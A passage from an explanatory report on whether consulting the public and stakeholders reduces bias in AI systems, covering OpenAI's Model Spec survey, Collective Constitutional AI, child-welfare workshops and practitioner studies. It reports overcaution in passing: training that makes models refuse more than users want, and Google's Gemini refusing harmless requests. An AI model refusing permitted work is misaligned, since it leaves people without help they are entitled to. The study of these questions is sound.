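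The comparison with earlier practice has to cover each group separately. Suppose the office used to answer messages in order of arrival, and urgent ones waited four days on average. With the model, four-fifths of urgent messages wait one day, but the remaining fifth, which are about home care, wait six. The average wait has halved to two days, but people who have lost their home care wait longer than they did before.

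## How is a language model's intended behaviour tested with the public?

A benefits office can ask some of its claimants to judge messages because it knows who they are and what its model has to decide. A chatbot developer serves people in many countries, who may ask about a tax return, a bereavement or an election. Often no past record shows which answer was right, so the developer has to decide what a good answer would be.

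A company can build its decisions about intended behaviour into a language model in several ways. In one common method, raters follow written instructions to rank alternative answers to the same prompt. The company trains a second model to predict those rankings, then trains the language model to give answers that the second model scores highly. It can also use graders, which are programs or language models that score answers against a written standard. If raters are instructed to prefer cautious answers, the model will tend to refuse more requests, whether or not its users want that.

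A company can also state the behaviour it wants in a model specification. OpenAI calls its specification the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls Claude's a constitution. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Anthropic includes the constitution in Claude's training data, and Claude models use it to generate practice conversations for further training. OpenAI combines hard rules that users cannot override with defaults that they can. It accepts in the *Model Spec* (2025) that its defaults will not work for everyone.

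OpenAI explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that any employee can propose a change to the Model Spec, dozens have written parts of it, and staff from several departments approve the final version. The company publishes the Model Spec partly so that outsiders can tell "whether a behavior is a bug or a feature". A chatbot may refuse a request because the developers wanted it to, because a grader misapplied their rules, or because the training did not work as planned. Consulting the public about the specification helps mainly with refusals that the developers intended.

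### Google's images of people

In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating images of people, about three weeks after launching the feature. Raghavan (2024) explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that Google had expected that someone who asked for a picture of football players, or of a person walking a dog, might want to see a range of people. Google tuned the feature to show one, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", such as requests for people in a particular historical setting. Some of the resulting images were inaccurate or offensive.

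The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. The inaccurate historical images, by contrast, followed from Google's own expectation, which was sensible for a picture of a dog walker but wrong for one of, say, a medieval English king.

Asking people in a survey whether pictures should show a range of people would probably not have revealed the problem, because many respondents would also have been thinking of requests such as a picture of a dog walker. A historian could have found it quickly by reading fifty sample requests and marking the ones that called for a particular kind of person.

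### OpenAI's comparison with public preferences

OpenAI used specific cases when it tested its Model Spec with the public. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), published that August, describes the process:

1. The company recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States.
2. It prepared prompts for which the ideal answer might be a matter of opinion, with four possible answers to each. It generated three of the answers to represent different views and took the other from its GPT-4o model.
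3. Each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts, ranked the answers to each and explained the ranking.
4. A language model called the Model Spec Ranker ranked the same answers by applying the written specification.
5. The researchers looked for the largest disagreements and turned them into proposed changes.
6. Internal reviewers decided which proposals to adopt.

On average, the participants agreed with the ranker about 80 percent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

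The figure of 80 percent is less impressive than it sounds if it refers to pairs of answers. Two random rankings would put half of all pairs in the same order, so the kappa would be

(0.80 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.60

This is almost the same as the 0.58 between the developers and claimants in the benefits-office example, where the disagreements were serious.

The researchers tried two ways of turning disagreements into proposals. In one, a language model proposed changes to the specification and kept those that brought the ranker's judgements closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the participants' answers and wrote proposals, and a language model checked whether the participants' reasons supported each proposal. The researcher noticed things that the automated method missed. For example, the researcher inferred from one conversation that participants would want the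 chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. However, one researcher could not read all the reasons given by a much larger group.

The table gives three of OpenAI's decisions, which OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) reproduces from the company's announcement.

| Proposal | Decision | OpenAI's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Make clear that the model may write political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic, politician or party | Adopted | The existing wording needed clarifying |
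| Allow more tailored political content | Refused | It could help people target individuals with political messages on a large scale |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | It fits the company's earlier intentions, but the safeguards need more work |

Many participants supported the proposals that OpenAI refused or deferred. The change OpenAI adopted kept the existing ban on manipulating a person or group by exploiting their characteristics. In these examples, the public changed the specification's wording more than its substance.

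OpenAI had a good reason not to let the participants' preferences settle whether to allow political targeting. The participants compared individual answers, and nobody can tell from one tailored message how a million such messages would affect an election. But this is also a weakness in the questions, because OpenAI could have described the risk to the participants and asked them again. If most had changed their minds, it would have had public support for its refusal, and if not, it would have known that they disagreed about the risk itself.

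#### What the design could miss

OpenAI chose the prompts, which covered 12 sections of the Model Spec that it thought people might consider subjective, according to *CoVal*, a follow-up from the same company (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026). These sections did not include the chain of command, which gives OpenAI's instructions priority over those of developers and users. Participants could therefore object only where the company already expected disagreement, although outsiders are most useful for finding disagreement it doesn't expect.

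Participants also had to read English, though they could explain their rankings in their own language. A Kenyan who reads only Swahili could not take part, and may want different things from a chatbot than a Kenyan who reads English at work.

A more technical problem is that the specification leaves many cases open, and in those cases the ranker may use the data on human preferences that OpenAI had previously trained it on. Suppose a study compares 100 pairs of answers, and the specification settles only 60 of them. The participants agree with the ranker on 42 of those, or 70 percent. For the other 40 pairs, the ranker uses what people usually prefer, and the participants agree with it on 38. Total agreement is 80 percent, but nearly half of it comes from pairs the specification doesn't settle.

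OpenAI acknowledges that the ranker's training probably influenced its rankings, and recommends repeating the comparison with different models. OpenAI could also give the ranker an altered specification. If the rankings hardly changed, they would be poor evidence about the written rules.

OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected their views, a step that the Diverse Voices method includes. It focused on shared preferences, so the average of 80 percent could hide a group that disagreed much more often. The company says it wants to study such disagreements in future, because they can reveal cultural divides where no single default would satisfy everyone.

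### Asking people for their criteria

A ranking alone does not show why someone prefers an answer. In the original study, participants also rated prepared criteria for a good answer on a scale from −10 (something to avoid) to 10 (something to do), and could add their own. Hitzig and colleagues published about 15,000 of these criteria for 986 prompts.

The criteria reveal conflicts that a ranking would hide. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was that the answer should avoid moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another was that it should explain the Islamic context. The researchers also made a shorter version of the data with up to four compatible criteria for each prompt. For this prompt, they left out the Islamic context and kept a point about gender equality. They warn that the shorter version often reflects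 the dominant views among the participants.

To score an answer against the full set of criteria, Hitzig and colleagues add up the contributions of the criteria it meets and divide by the highest possible total. Each criterion contributes

average rating × n^(1/4)

where n is the number of people who rated it. If 16 people give a criterion an average rating of 8, it contributes 8 × 2 = 16. If one person gives it an 8, it contributes only 8. Participants did not see the criteria that others had added, so each of these had a rating only from its author. Someone who noticed a problem that everyone else had missed could not persuade them, and the formula gave that person's criterion less weight.

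The researchers then tested the scores on new answers to 140 of the prompts. They recruited 685 of the original participants and 297 new people from 31 countries. When two answers had different scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The scores matched the combined ranking of all participants on about 75 percent of pairs. The criteria therefore capture some of what people want, but they only weakly predict any one person's preferences. In this test, the researchers did not ask participants whether they accepted OpenAI's changes to the Model Spec.

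### Writing a constitution from public statements

OpenAI's participants responded to a specification the company had already written, whereas members of the public proposed the rules themselves in an earlier experiment by researchers at Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) report recruiting a sample of 1,002 American adults for this experiment that matched the population by age, gender, income and region. They excluded people who had never heard of generative AI, because such people had given unusable answers in a pilot.

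The participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants had to vote on 30 statements before adding any, which reduced duplicates. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

Moderators removed duplicate, offensive and irrelevant statements, leaving 275. They counted "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because the model could not report anything. That reason was reasonable for a chatbot that could only write text, but it would be a poor one in a consultation about an agent that can send emails.

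The researchers then sorted the participants into two groups by how they voted and gave each statement a consensus score:

score = (share of group A who agree) × (share of group B who agree)

They kept statements that scored at least 0.723. They chose this threshold only because it left 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. Finally, they merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions for training. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

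*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes this process as a kind of rule by the majority, which is only partly fair. If 95 percent of one group and 40 percent of the other support a statement, it scores 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38 and fails, even if the first group is much larger. But a minority spread across both groups can still be outvoted. If blind people make up 2 percent of each group and all of them object to a rule that everyone else supports, the rule scores 0.98 × 0.98 ≈ 0.96 and passes easily.

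#### What changed in the model

The researchers trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. The two constitutions shared about half of their ideas. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on making answers accessible, including to people with disabilities.

Both models did about equally well on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. They differed on a test of whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question doesn't give enough information to answer it. *Collective Constitutional AI* reports that the model trained on the public's constitution was less biased in all nine categories. The improvement was comparatively large for disability, which fits the public's emphasis on accessibility.

 

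This evidence is encouraging but limited. The researchers trained only one model on each constitution, so the experiment cannot show how much two models trained on the same constitution would have differed. The same rules would also have brought the same benefit whoever wrote them. Anthropic could have written a rule about disability, but its constitution had no specific focus on accessibility until the public supplied one.

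Other results were mixed. The public's model matched the opinions of every American political group, from very conservative to very liberal, slightly less closely than the other model did, probably because it declined to give an opinion more often. Human raters found the two models about equally helpful. They would have judged one model less harmful in about 53 percent of comparisons, but it is unclear which one, because the researchers label the same scores "harmfulness" in one place and "harmlessness" in another.

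Huang and colleagues did not ask the public what the model should do when two principles conflict, so this was left to the model. They also did not measure how closely the model followed each principle, a gap that *C3AI* (2025) points out too. In March 2026, OpenAI tried to fill this gap for its own specification by releasing a set of test scenarios that covers as many of the statements in the Model Spec as possible.

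### Anthropic's later consultations

Anthropic's 2023 constitution was a short set of principles from sources such as the UN's declaration of human rights and Apple's terms of service. The version it published in January 2026 has 79 pages, according to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*. Results from one-line principles may not apply to a document that long.

In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues thank external reviewers and list several Claude models as authors. Anthropic says it asked people from different fields and traditions for their views on the document, and these exchanges have grown into a wider research programme. The programme's first conversations were with religious, philosophical and cultural communities that have long thought about virtue and character.

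Scholars of virtue are well placed to question what Anthropic means by good character, but other parts of the constitution need different critics. In the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, the legal scholar Yuval Shany reads the constitution as generally putting Anthropic's interests ahead of those of users and the businesses that build on Claude. Users and businesses have more at stake in that ranking than scholars of virtue do.

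### Which stakeholders a model puts first

Training can also give a model priorities that the public has not been consulted on. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, compared versions of Llama 3.1, a small model from Meta, from before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Each version ranked five stakeholders (shareholders, employees, customers, local communities and sustainability) 50 times for each of eight business decisions, such as how to cut costs.

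| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders ranked first | 69% | 28% |
| Customers ranked first | 8% | 42% |
| Distance from equal priority | 0.316 | 0.300 |

To calculate the distance, Park gave five points to the stakeholder ranked first, four to the second, and so on down to one. He converted the points into shares and added up how far each share was from 20 percent. A model that always gave the same ranking would score 0.4, so both versions were far from treating the stakeholders equally. The training changed which stakeholders the model favoured but barely reduced the imbalance.

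Park describes the new priorities as values the vendor embedded in the model. The experiment cannot show that Meta intended them, because the comparison combines the effects of everything Meta did between the two versions. It also covers only one small model. Equal priority is not always right, since employees have a stronger claim in a decision about layoffs than in one about packaging.

In another experiment, Park tested whether a firm could change a model's advice by describing the firm's circumstances. One of the 20 dilemmas was whether to halt food production when contamination was rising but still within the legal limit. The prompts added pressure from shareholders, a financial crisis or competitors. Park looked at cases where a model had at first favoured the option that fitted its vendor's stated values, such as halting production. Under pressure, Llama's usual recommendation switched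 in 67 percent of these tests before the assistant training and in 9 percent after it. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini switched in 25 percent and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 in 2 percent.

Resistance to pressure is welcome when the issue is contaminated food. But a firm that has consulted its staff and customers may have good reasons to want different priorities, and it cannot retrain a model it does not own. Park concludes that better prompts will not solve this problem, but the evidence does not fully support this, because the prompts described pressures on the firm without telling the model which priorities to follow. Before buying a model, a firm could put its stakeholders' agreed priorities into the prompt and check whether the recommendations change.

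## What do studies show about whether consultation reduces bias?

Consultation reduces bias only if the people consulted raise a concern the developers did not already have, the developers act on it, and the resulting model treats people better. A study can find many new concerns without showing that any model improved. OpenAI's survey, for example, led to changes in its Model Spec, but those changes alone do not show that its chatbot treats anyone better.

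### Whether consultation raises new concerns

Some of the best evidence comes from child welfare. In *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022) held seven online workshops with 35 people, mostly people who worked in the child welfare system and parents who had dealt with it. The researchers worked independently of any agency, so they could ask whether agencies should use predictive models at all.

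Most participants opposed the models. Of the 32 who answered a survey, 19 disagreed that current models would lead to better outcomes, 5 agreed and 8 were neutral. Their reasons are more useful to a developer than these totals. One woman, who had grown up in foster care and now ran a private agency, objected to how models use a family's earlier cases. She argued that if a family has had six open cases, the agency has failed to help it six times, so the number is "measuring the system" rather than the parents. She wanted the data to include which social worker handled each case and what help the family received.

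Other participants objected to using postcodes, since a neighbour's record is no evidence about how someone treats their own children. Caseworkers worried that managers would blame them for overruling a high score, or for disregarding one if a child then died. Participants also suggested other tools, such as software to advise when a report of suspected abuse is unnecessary, for teachers and others legally required to make such reports. Some wanted agencies to spend the money on families instead.

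They disagreed on some points. Some liked the idea of using models to offer families help, while others feared this would bring more families under surveillance. An administrator suggested replacing the label "high risk" with "high need", but others did not want a model to label them at all.

The survey totals do not show what affected families in general think. The researchers recruited 13 people through an organisation for affected parents, which also trains parent advocates, and most of the others through emails forwarded by contacts. Few participants had been in foster care as children, so the workshops mostly lacked the people the system is meant to protect. However, the discussions probably did not create the opposition, because participants gave similar answers before and after.

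Stapleton and colleagues conclude that agencies should not use these models, but their workshops support only the narrower conclusion that people who know the system have specific objections that developers ought to answer. Participants had heard only a ten-minute introduction to the models, and only two had significant technical knowledge of the subject. The researchers also did not ask any developers which objections were new to them.

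Several of the same researchers had earlier asked a smaller group narrower questions. For *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, Cheng, Bullock and colleagues (2021) interviewed eight social-work students, five of whom had experience as social workers, and four parents. They recruited the parents through social media and parent groups, and did not look for families that an agency had investigated. Participants considered three rules of fairness for each of five characteristics: the child's age and gender, the family's race and use of public assistance, and the alleged abuser's gender.

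| Rule | What it requires | Share of answers in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds | Equal rates of false alarms and missed cases in each group | 66.7% |
| Statistical parity | An equal share of each group flagged as high risk | 43.3% |
| Unawareness | A model that ignores the characteristic | 41.7% |

These percentages are hard to interpret because participants understood the questions differently. Some thought the researchers were asking whether equal rates would be enough to make a model fair, some whether a fair model must have equal rates, and some whether developers should force the rates to be equal.

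Participants also compared 14 pairs of synthetic cases modelled on real ones from Allegheny County. They were unanimous on only one pair, in which one allegation was more serious than the other. When two cases differed only in the child's age, six people would have given priority to the younger child and five would have treated both alike.

One student's comment was probably more useful to a developer than the votes. She pointed out that fewer adults see children under five, who are not yet at school, so a higher rate of reports about older children does not mean they are abused more. A developer who uses reports as a proxy for abuse could investigate this.

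### Whether developers act on the concerns

Stapleton and colleagues worked independently of agencies, so they could ask whether the models should exist, but they acknowledge that agencies have "no reason to listen" to their suggestions. They contrast their work with an earlier study whose researchers worked with an agency. Those researchers asked only about particular design choices, but may have had more influence on the tool.

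In another project, the people who ran the consultation also built the model. Suresh (2023), in *Context and Participation in Machine Learning*, describes a tool for activists who record feminicide, the gender-related killing of women and girls. Official records are often incomplete, so the activists search news reports, most of which are irrelevant and many of which are distressing. Suresh and her collaborators trained a model to pick out relevant articles, which the tool emails to the activists every day. They labelled 399 English articles with one activist group and 424 Spanish articles with another. In tests on the same data, the English version classified 84.8 percent of articles correctly and the Spanish version 81.6 percent.

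Seven groups then tried the tool for two months in 2021. Women Count USA, which records all feminicides in the United States and had helped prepare the English articles, found the results very relevant. A group that records killings of Black women found about four in ten articles relevant.

Two other groups received almost nothing they could use. The African American Policy Forum monitors police violence against Black women. The Sovereign Bodies Institute records missing and murdered Indigenous women, girls and two-spirit people (some Indigenous people use "two-spirit" for gender identities other than male and female). One of its activists said she was spending more time than usual searching because the tool sent her so many irrelevant articles.

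The expected outcome was partly at fault. The developers had labelled any feminicide as a correct result, but these two groups were looking for something more specific. The accuracy figures did not show this mismatch because the test used the same labels.

The researchers responded by asking both groups for articles from their own databases and using these as examples of relevant results. But the new model for the Policy Forum mostly found articles about police violence against Black men and crimes that the police were investigating. The one for the Sovereign Bodies Institute found general news about the campaign for Indigenous women. The researchers therefore added articles like these as examples of what to leave out.

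They also replaced the single label with two. For the Policy Forum, one label recorded whether an article was about police violence (A) and the other whether it was about a feminicide (B). The most successful design followed a basic rule of probability:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

One model estimated P(A), the probability that an article was about police violence, from all the articles. Another, trained only on the articles about police violence, estimated P(B | A), the probability that a case of police violence was also a feminicide. An article with an 80 percent chance of being about police violence, and a 10 percent chance of being about a feminicide if it is, would score 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, so the tool would not send it.

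This design scored 0.92 for both groups on a measure of how well a model ranks relevant articles above others, where 1 is perfect. A single model trained to find the combination directly scored 0.88 for the Policy Forum and 0.89 for the Sovereign Bodies Institute.

The developers clearly acted on the groups' complaints, but it is less clear how much the tool improved. The scores compare the new designs with one another, not with the version the groups had complained about. About a third of the test articles were relevant, probably a much higher share than in the daily news. The researchers could not check the results for Black women specifically because they did not label victims' race, which is difficult to infer from most articles. The two groups were still trying the new models when Suresh wrote the thesis.

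These developers were also unusually willing to listen, since they had started the project to help such groups, whereas a company with a deadline might have accepted 84.8 percent.

#### What developers say about their own teams

de Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes (2026), in *The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development*, asked professionals at a company in Brazil and Portugal how diversity affected their work. The 25 participants worked on four projects: sign-language translation, face recognition for a cosmetics firm, models of industrial equipment, and language models for education. They credited diverse teams with noticing bias earlier, having more empathy for users and making fairer decisions.

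The most convincing answers describe a specific change. One participant said a deaf colleague had led the team to reconsider how people would interact with the product. Another said the team had revised a data set to include people with vitiligo, a condition that causes pale patches on the skin.

Interviews like these can show how a concern reached a team and what the team says it did next, but not how often this happens, whether the product made fewer errors afterwards, or whether a less diverse team would have made the same change. The researchers did not measure any model's performance. They also suggest that participants may have given socially desirable answers, since nobody reported the conflict or other drawbacks that earlier research on diverse teams has found.

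The reported recording and interview times also conflict. The researchers give a total of 4 hours and 49 minutes of recordings, but say that each interview lasted at least 23 minutes. Even if three of the 25 participants answered only in writing, the other 22 interviews would have taken more than eight hours.

Unlike a deaf person at a consultation, a deaf colleague is there when the team makes its decisions and can object again the following week, so these accounts may overstate what a single workshop would achieve.

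#### When acting on a concern does not help

Developers and managers can take a concern seriously and still respond badly. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz (2020) randomly assigned business decision-makers to read different arguments about fairness in AI. Those who read that algorithmic bias is inescapable were more likely to abandon an AI system in favour of human review, even when the system reduced gender and racial disparities. Those who read arguments comparing the system with existing practice were less likely to abandon it. The study did not test consultation, but it suggests that developers should ask stakeholders how a model compares with existing practice, as well as what is wrong with it.

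### Whether the resulting model treats people better

In *Preventing Harmful Data Practices by using Participatory Input*, Simson, Draxler and colleagues (2025) tested whether the public would make good design decisions. They recruited 517 people, mainly through a website where volunteers take part in music research. The hypothetical task was to predict whether Americans with incomes below 30,000 dollars had public health insurance, so that an information campaign could reach those without it.

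Participants made up to eight decisions, four about the model and four about how to test it. The decisions about the model were:

- which of nine racial and ethnic groups to include in the training data
- whether the model should use race, sex, both or neither
- which of four ways to use to record income
- whether to use a simple model or a complex one

There are 2⁹ − 1 = 511 ways to include at least one of the nine groups, so the number of possible models is

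511 × 4 × 4 × 2 = 16,352.

The researchers built all the models and measured each one's predictive performance and fairness. They defined fairness by the largest gap between any two racial groups on a measure of accuracy.

The model most popular with participants included every group, used both race and sex, left income as recorded and was complex. It was close to the best available trade-off between performance and fairness, so neither could be improved much without worsening the other. The most popular way of testing the models was also sound. It used data from the whole population and compared all the racial groups separately.

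This is encouraging, but the baseline was easy to beat. It gave equal weight to every possible model, and only 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 of the 16,352 were trained on data from all nine groups. The average model used data from four or five. A developer who kept all the data would probably have done better than most of these models without consulting anyone.

In defence of the comparison, developers do not always keep all the data. Simson and colleagues cite a review of 59 studies that used data from COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, 38 of which left out some racial groups. The public's most popular choice was better than leaving groups out, but the second most popular choice of training data was to include only White people. The researchers suspect that the wording of the question contributed to this, so explaining the decision differently might have changed which choice was most popular.

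The study also provides little evidence about biased targets, because participants could not question whether insurance coverage was the right thing to predict. They were internet volunteers from many countries, not necessarily people who might miss out on the campaign, and nobody used the model.

#### An experiment with about 400 engineers

*Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised experiment on where biased predictions come from. About 400 engineers each wrote a program to predict people's scores on a standard maths test from biographical details like those in a job application. Around four-fifths of the engineers were taking a university course in machine learning, and the rest were freelancers. Each program then predicted the scores of the same 20,000 people, whose real scores the researchers knew. In some cases, the researchers also changed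 only the person's gender to see whether the prediction changed.

The engineers were randomly assigned to four conditions. The biased data contained an unrepresentative selection of people, which Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) describe in their registered plan as biased against women.

| Training data | Additional help | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Representative | None | Less bias than with the biased data |
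| Biased | None | The baseline |
| Biased | A reminder that the data might be biased | More accurate predictions, mostly because they were less scattered, not less biased |
| Biased | The reminder and a plain guide to correcting the data | Less bias among engineers who understood the guide, but most did not follow it and did worse than those who received only the reminder |

The training data mattered most. About a third of the benefit of better data came from engineers working harder when they received it. They spent more hours on their programs and responded more strongly to incentives, which the researchers also varied at random.

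Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women, members of minorities or people with low scores on a test of implicit gender bias wrote less biased programs. There may still have been a difference, especially for Black and Latino engineers, who made up only about 5 percent of the engineers, or roughly 20 people across four conditions.

The engineers' errors were correlated within demographic groups, particularly by gender. Averaging two men's predictions therefore tended to preserve their shared errors, while averaging across genders improved the predictions. If two judges are equally accurate and their errors are uncorrelated, averaging their predictions halves the variance. A firm could therefore benefit from a mixed-gender team even if none of the women wrote a less biased program than the men.

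This experiment tested the value of combining different engineers' work, not of consultation. The engineers did not discuss the task, and nobody asked the people whose scores they were predicting for their views. The researchers combined the predictions mathematically afterwards. All the engineers' predictions were also judged against the same maths test scores, so there was no expected outcome to dispute. People who were consulted might have asked whether a maths score is a fair way to choose employees, but a more accurate average of the predictions cannot answer that question.

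The researchers varied who was in the data but kept the target the same, so their finding that data mattered most does not mean that biased targets matter little. If they had given some engineers a poor proxy for mathematical ability, they might have found that this had a large effect too.

The reminder is the part of the experiment most relevant to consultation because it raised a concern and left developers to address it. It made their predictions more accurate but did little to reduce bias. A stakeholder might do better by explaining who is missing from the data and why, but the experiment did not test this.

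### Comparing models built with and without consultation

The most direct test would be to build the same model twice, once with consultation and once without, and compare how the two versions treat people. None of these studies of predictive models did this. Simson and colleagues came closest, but they compared the public's choices with every possible combination of choices, not with those a team of developers would have made.

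Huang and colleagues compared a language model trained on a constitution based on public input with one that was not. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias, but they trained only one model of each kind.

Developers also have few examples to study of AI systems designed with stakeholders' input. Simson and colleagues cite a review of 80 AI projects that involved the public or other stakeholders. Only 10 percent of the projects included them in design tasks such as choosing a model or its features.

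Even with two versions of a model to compare, researchers would have to decide how to score them. Suppose patients had persuaded the makers of the health-cost algorithm to predict illness instead of cost. In Obermeyer and colleagues' data, patients selected by predicted illness accounted for a smaller share of costs than those selected by predicted cost. Researchers who scored both models on cost would therefore conclude that consultation had made the model worse.

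Scoring both versions against the stakeholders' own labels would instead tend to favor the model trained on those labels, even where the stakeholders were wrong. The researchers would need an outcome that neither model was trained to predict. For the benefits office that sorts urgent messages, they could randomly assign incoming messages to the two versions and count how many claimants lost their home care while waiting for a reply with each version.

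## When does consultation leave bias in place or add more?

A trial might find that consultation made no difference, even though the stakeholders had something useful to say, because the developers never asked them about the assumption that was wrong. Suppose the benefits office asks claimants which messages are urgent, but not why an ordinary reply takes ten days. The claimants can improve the order of the queue, but the office has already decided to have a queue and use a model to sort it.

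### When developers set the agenda

*Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) surveyed 130 people who work on AI systems, mostly about one particular system each. The most common ways of involving outsiders were to have them try a prototype (42 percent) or test how easy the system was to use (41 percent). Both usually happen after a team has decided what the system is for.

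The researchers also interviewed ten of the respondents. None had worked out a system's objective with its users or the other people it affected. Nearly all said their own managers or a customer's managers had imposed it, and only three had used outsiders' views to check whether it was worth pursuing. The exact survey percentages may not hold more widely, because 99 of the respondents came from a website that recruits research participants but could not select AI practitioners directly.

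Consultation on minor questions can also protect a bad decision. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warn against "participation-washing", where an organisation makes a show of involving people without giving them real influence. They point out that some cities require workshops before approving a building project, and that experts may hold the workshop and then ignore what people say. They argue mainly from other fields and do not measure how often this happens in machine learning. Kallina and colleagues offer some direct evidence, since one of their ten interviewees reported pressure to "try and get the answers that we want". Seven of the ten said that stakeholders' views could conflict with what managers or colleagues personally believed.

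Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, trace the problem to unequal power. They give the example of British colonial governments in Africa, which ruled through local chiefs in the 1920s and so made it look as if local people were taking part in government. They also see a milder risk in a current method for documenting data sets that gives participants fixed roles and clear tasks. Participants may improve the data but have little chance to object if someone uses it to build a system that targets refugees.

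Their example of people with real power is a group of Māori speakers in New Zealand, who in 2018 recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language in ten days, enough to build tools such as speech recognition. The speakers refused to share the recordings with companies because they wanted Māori people to build any such tools and be the main beneficiaries. They could refuse because they controlled something the companies wanted. Benefit claimants don't have that advantage, because the office can build its model without them if they boycott a workshop.

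These criticisms are a good reason to distrust a consultation that leaves out the main decision, but a weaker reason to stop consulting, because stopping would not give claimants any more power. Sloane and colleagues themselves recommend designing each consultation for its setting and documenting it. *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships* (2024) studies another remedy, brokers who manage the differences in power between developers and participants. At the least, developers should begin by asking whether to build the system. If managers have already decided to build it, they should say so in the invitation, so that people can judge whether the meeting is worth their time.

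Birhane and colleagues argue that consultations run by private bodies cannot replace democratic politics, especially where the state uses force. For example, a panel of parents could improve a child-welfare model, but the panel's approval would not give an agency the right to investigate families.

### Obstacles inside organisations

Developers who want to ask the right questions may still be unable to. Madaio, Egede and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems*, worked with 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies. They interviewed a manager from each team and led seven of the teams through two workshops to plan how to test their systems separately for different groups of people.

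The practitioners wanted to consult people at risk of poor results and experts who knew those people's situations. But their companies usually put them in touch only with customers and users, often just to get feedback on a product. They relied on their own experience instead, and some considered collecting test data from fellow employees, though one pointed out that such data would cover only people who "type like us, talk like us".

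Commercial pressure also affected what the teams counted as good performance. One team was building a model to detect fraudulent money transfers. The fraud specialists wanted the model to be as strict as possible, while the business side did not want to flag too many clients. The team brought the two sides together to agree, but did not include the people whose transfers the model might wrongly flag. The team's technical manager said, "the customer defines what is the best metric", and the customer was the company running the transfer platform.

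When the teams had to choose which groups to test first, they considered how badly each group might be harmed, but also how easy a problem would be to fix, how much bad publicity it might cause and how much the group mattered to sales. One practitioner said that problems with British English had been quick to fix, but speakers of British English are not the people most at risk. The researchers encouraged the teams to continue planning between the two workshops, which were two to six weeks apart, but none of them did.

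Hopkins and Booth (2021) conducted 17 interviews for *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech*, mainly at start-ups and other companies outside the large technology firms. Individual employees generally had more power to decide than those at large firms, but they had less money and less developed ways to check for bias. Many found the recommended practices too expensive.

One of these interviews shows that even a small consultation might be useful. Managers at a shopping company believed customers looked first at wedding dresses, then at honeymoons and finally at things for children. They wanted a model to predict when a customer was starting this sequence, but the team could not find the pattern in its data. The interviewee thought the team might lack the right data, or that fewer people lived this way than the managers assumed. Calling twenty customers would not have settled the matter,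 but it could have revealed customers who had children without marrying or who were buying a dress for a friend.

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025, suggests some progress. Since 2023, studies have more often found companies involving users, for example to look for failures that the developers had missed. Some recent studies also found teams considering bias while still formulating the problem. But users usually took part late and indirectly, through staff such as user researchers. More than 120 of the studies reported that companies gave responsible AI a lower priority than other development work. Most of this evidence comes from what practitioners told researchers, and only two studies ran controlled experiments.

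A concern can also change meaning on its way up to managers. King's College London's *Study finds fairness concerns in AI hiring are often reframed as risks* (2026) describes research in which 41 technology experts, personnel staff, AI companies and advisers often turned questions of fairness in AI recruitment into legal and reputational risks. If an applicant complains that late arrivals are a poor measure of a good employee, a manager may ask only whether using them is legal, which doesn't settle whether the applicant is right.

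More time and money will not help if nobody at the meeting can change the target. A team with a small budget should therefore spend it on questioning one important assumption, and invite the manager who would have to approve a different target.

### When the people consulted are biased

Consultation can introduce bias that the developers did not have. Some of Simson and colleagues' participants wanted to train a model only on White people, and following their advice would have added bias. People may also care more about other things than about fairness. Deng and colleagues cite a survey in which AI practitioners were more likely to put fairness ahead of performance, while the American public tended to prioritize safety and privacy.

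Some people prefer a biased system even when they can choose a fairer one. Tessa Charlesworth, a psychologist at Northwestern University's Kellogg School of Management, and her colleagues asked people which AI models they wanted to interact with. People were more likely to choose models that reflect the world as it is, including its biases, than models that might challenge their own biases. Charlesworth described this finding in Kellogg Insight's *Beware AI’s Very Human Biases* (2026) but did not give the number of participants or the size of the difference, so it is hard to know how strong the evidence is.

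*Do Humans Prefer Debiased AI Algorithms?* describes an online study of more than 200 college students. The researchers built a system to recommend college majors and then made a version with less gender bias. The new version was fairer and more accurate in their tests, but the students on average preferred the original. A developer who chose a version by asking students which they liked would have picked the more biased one.

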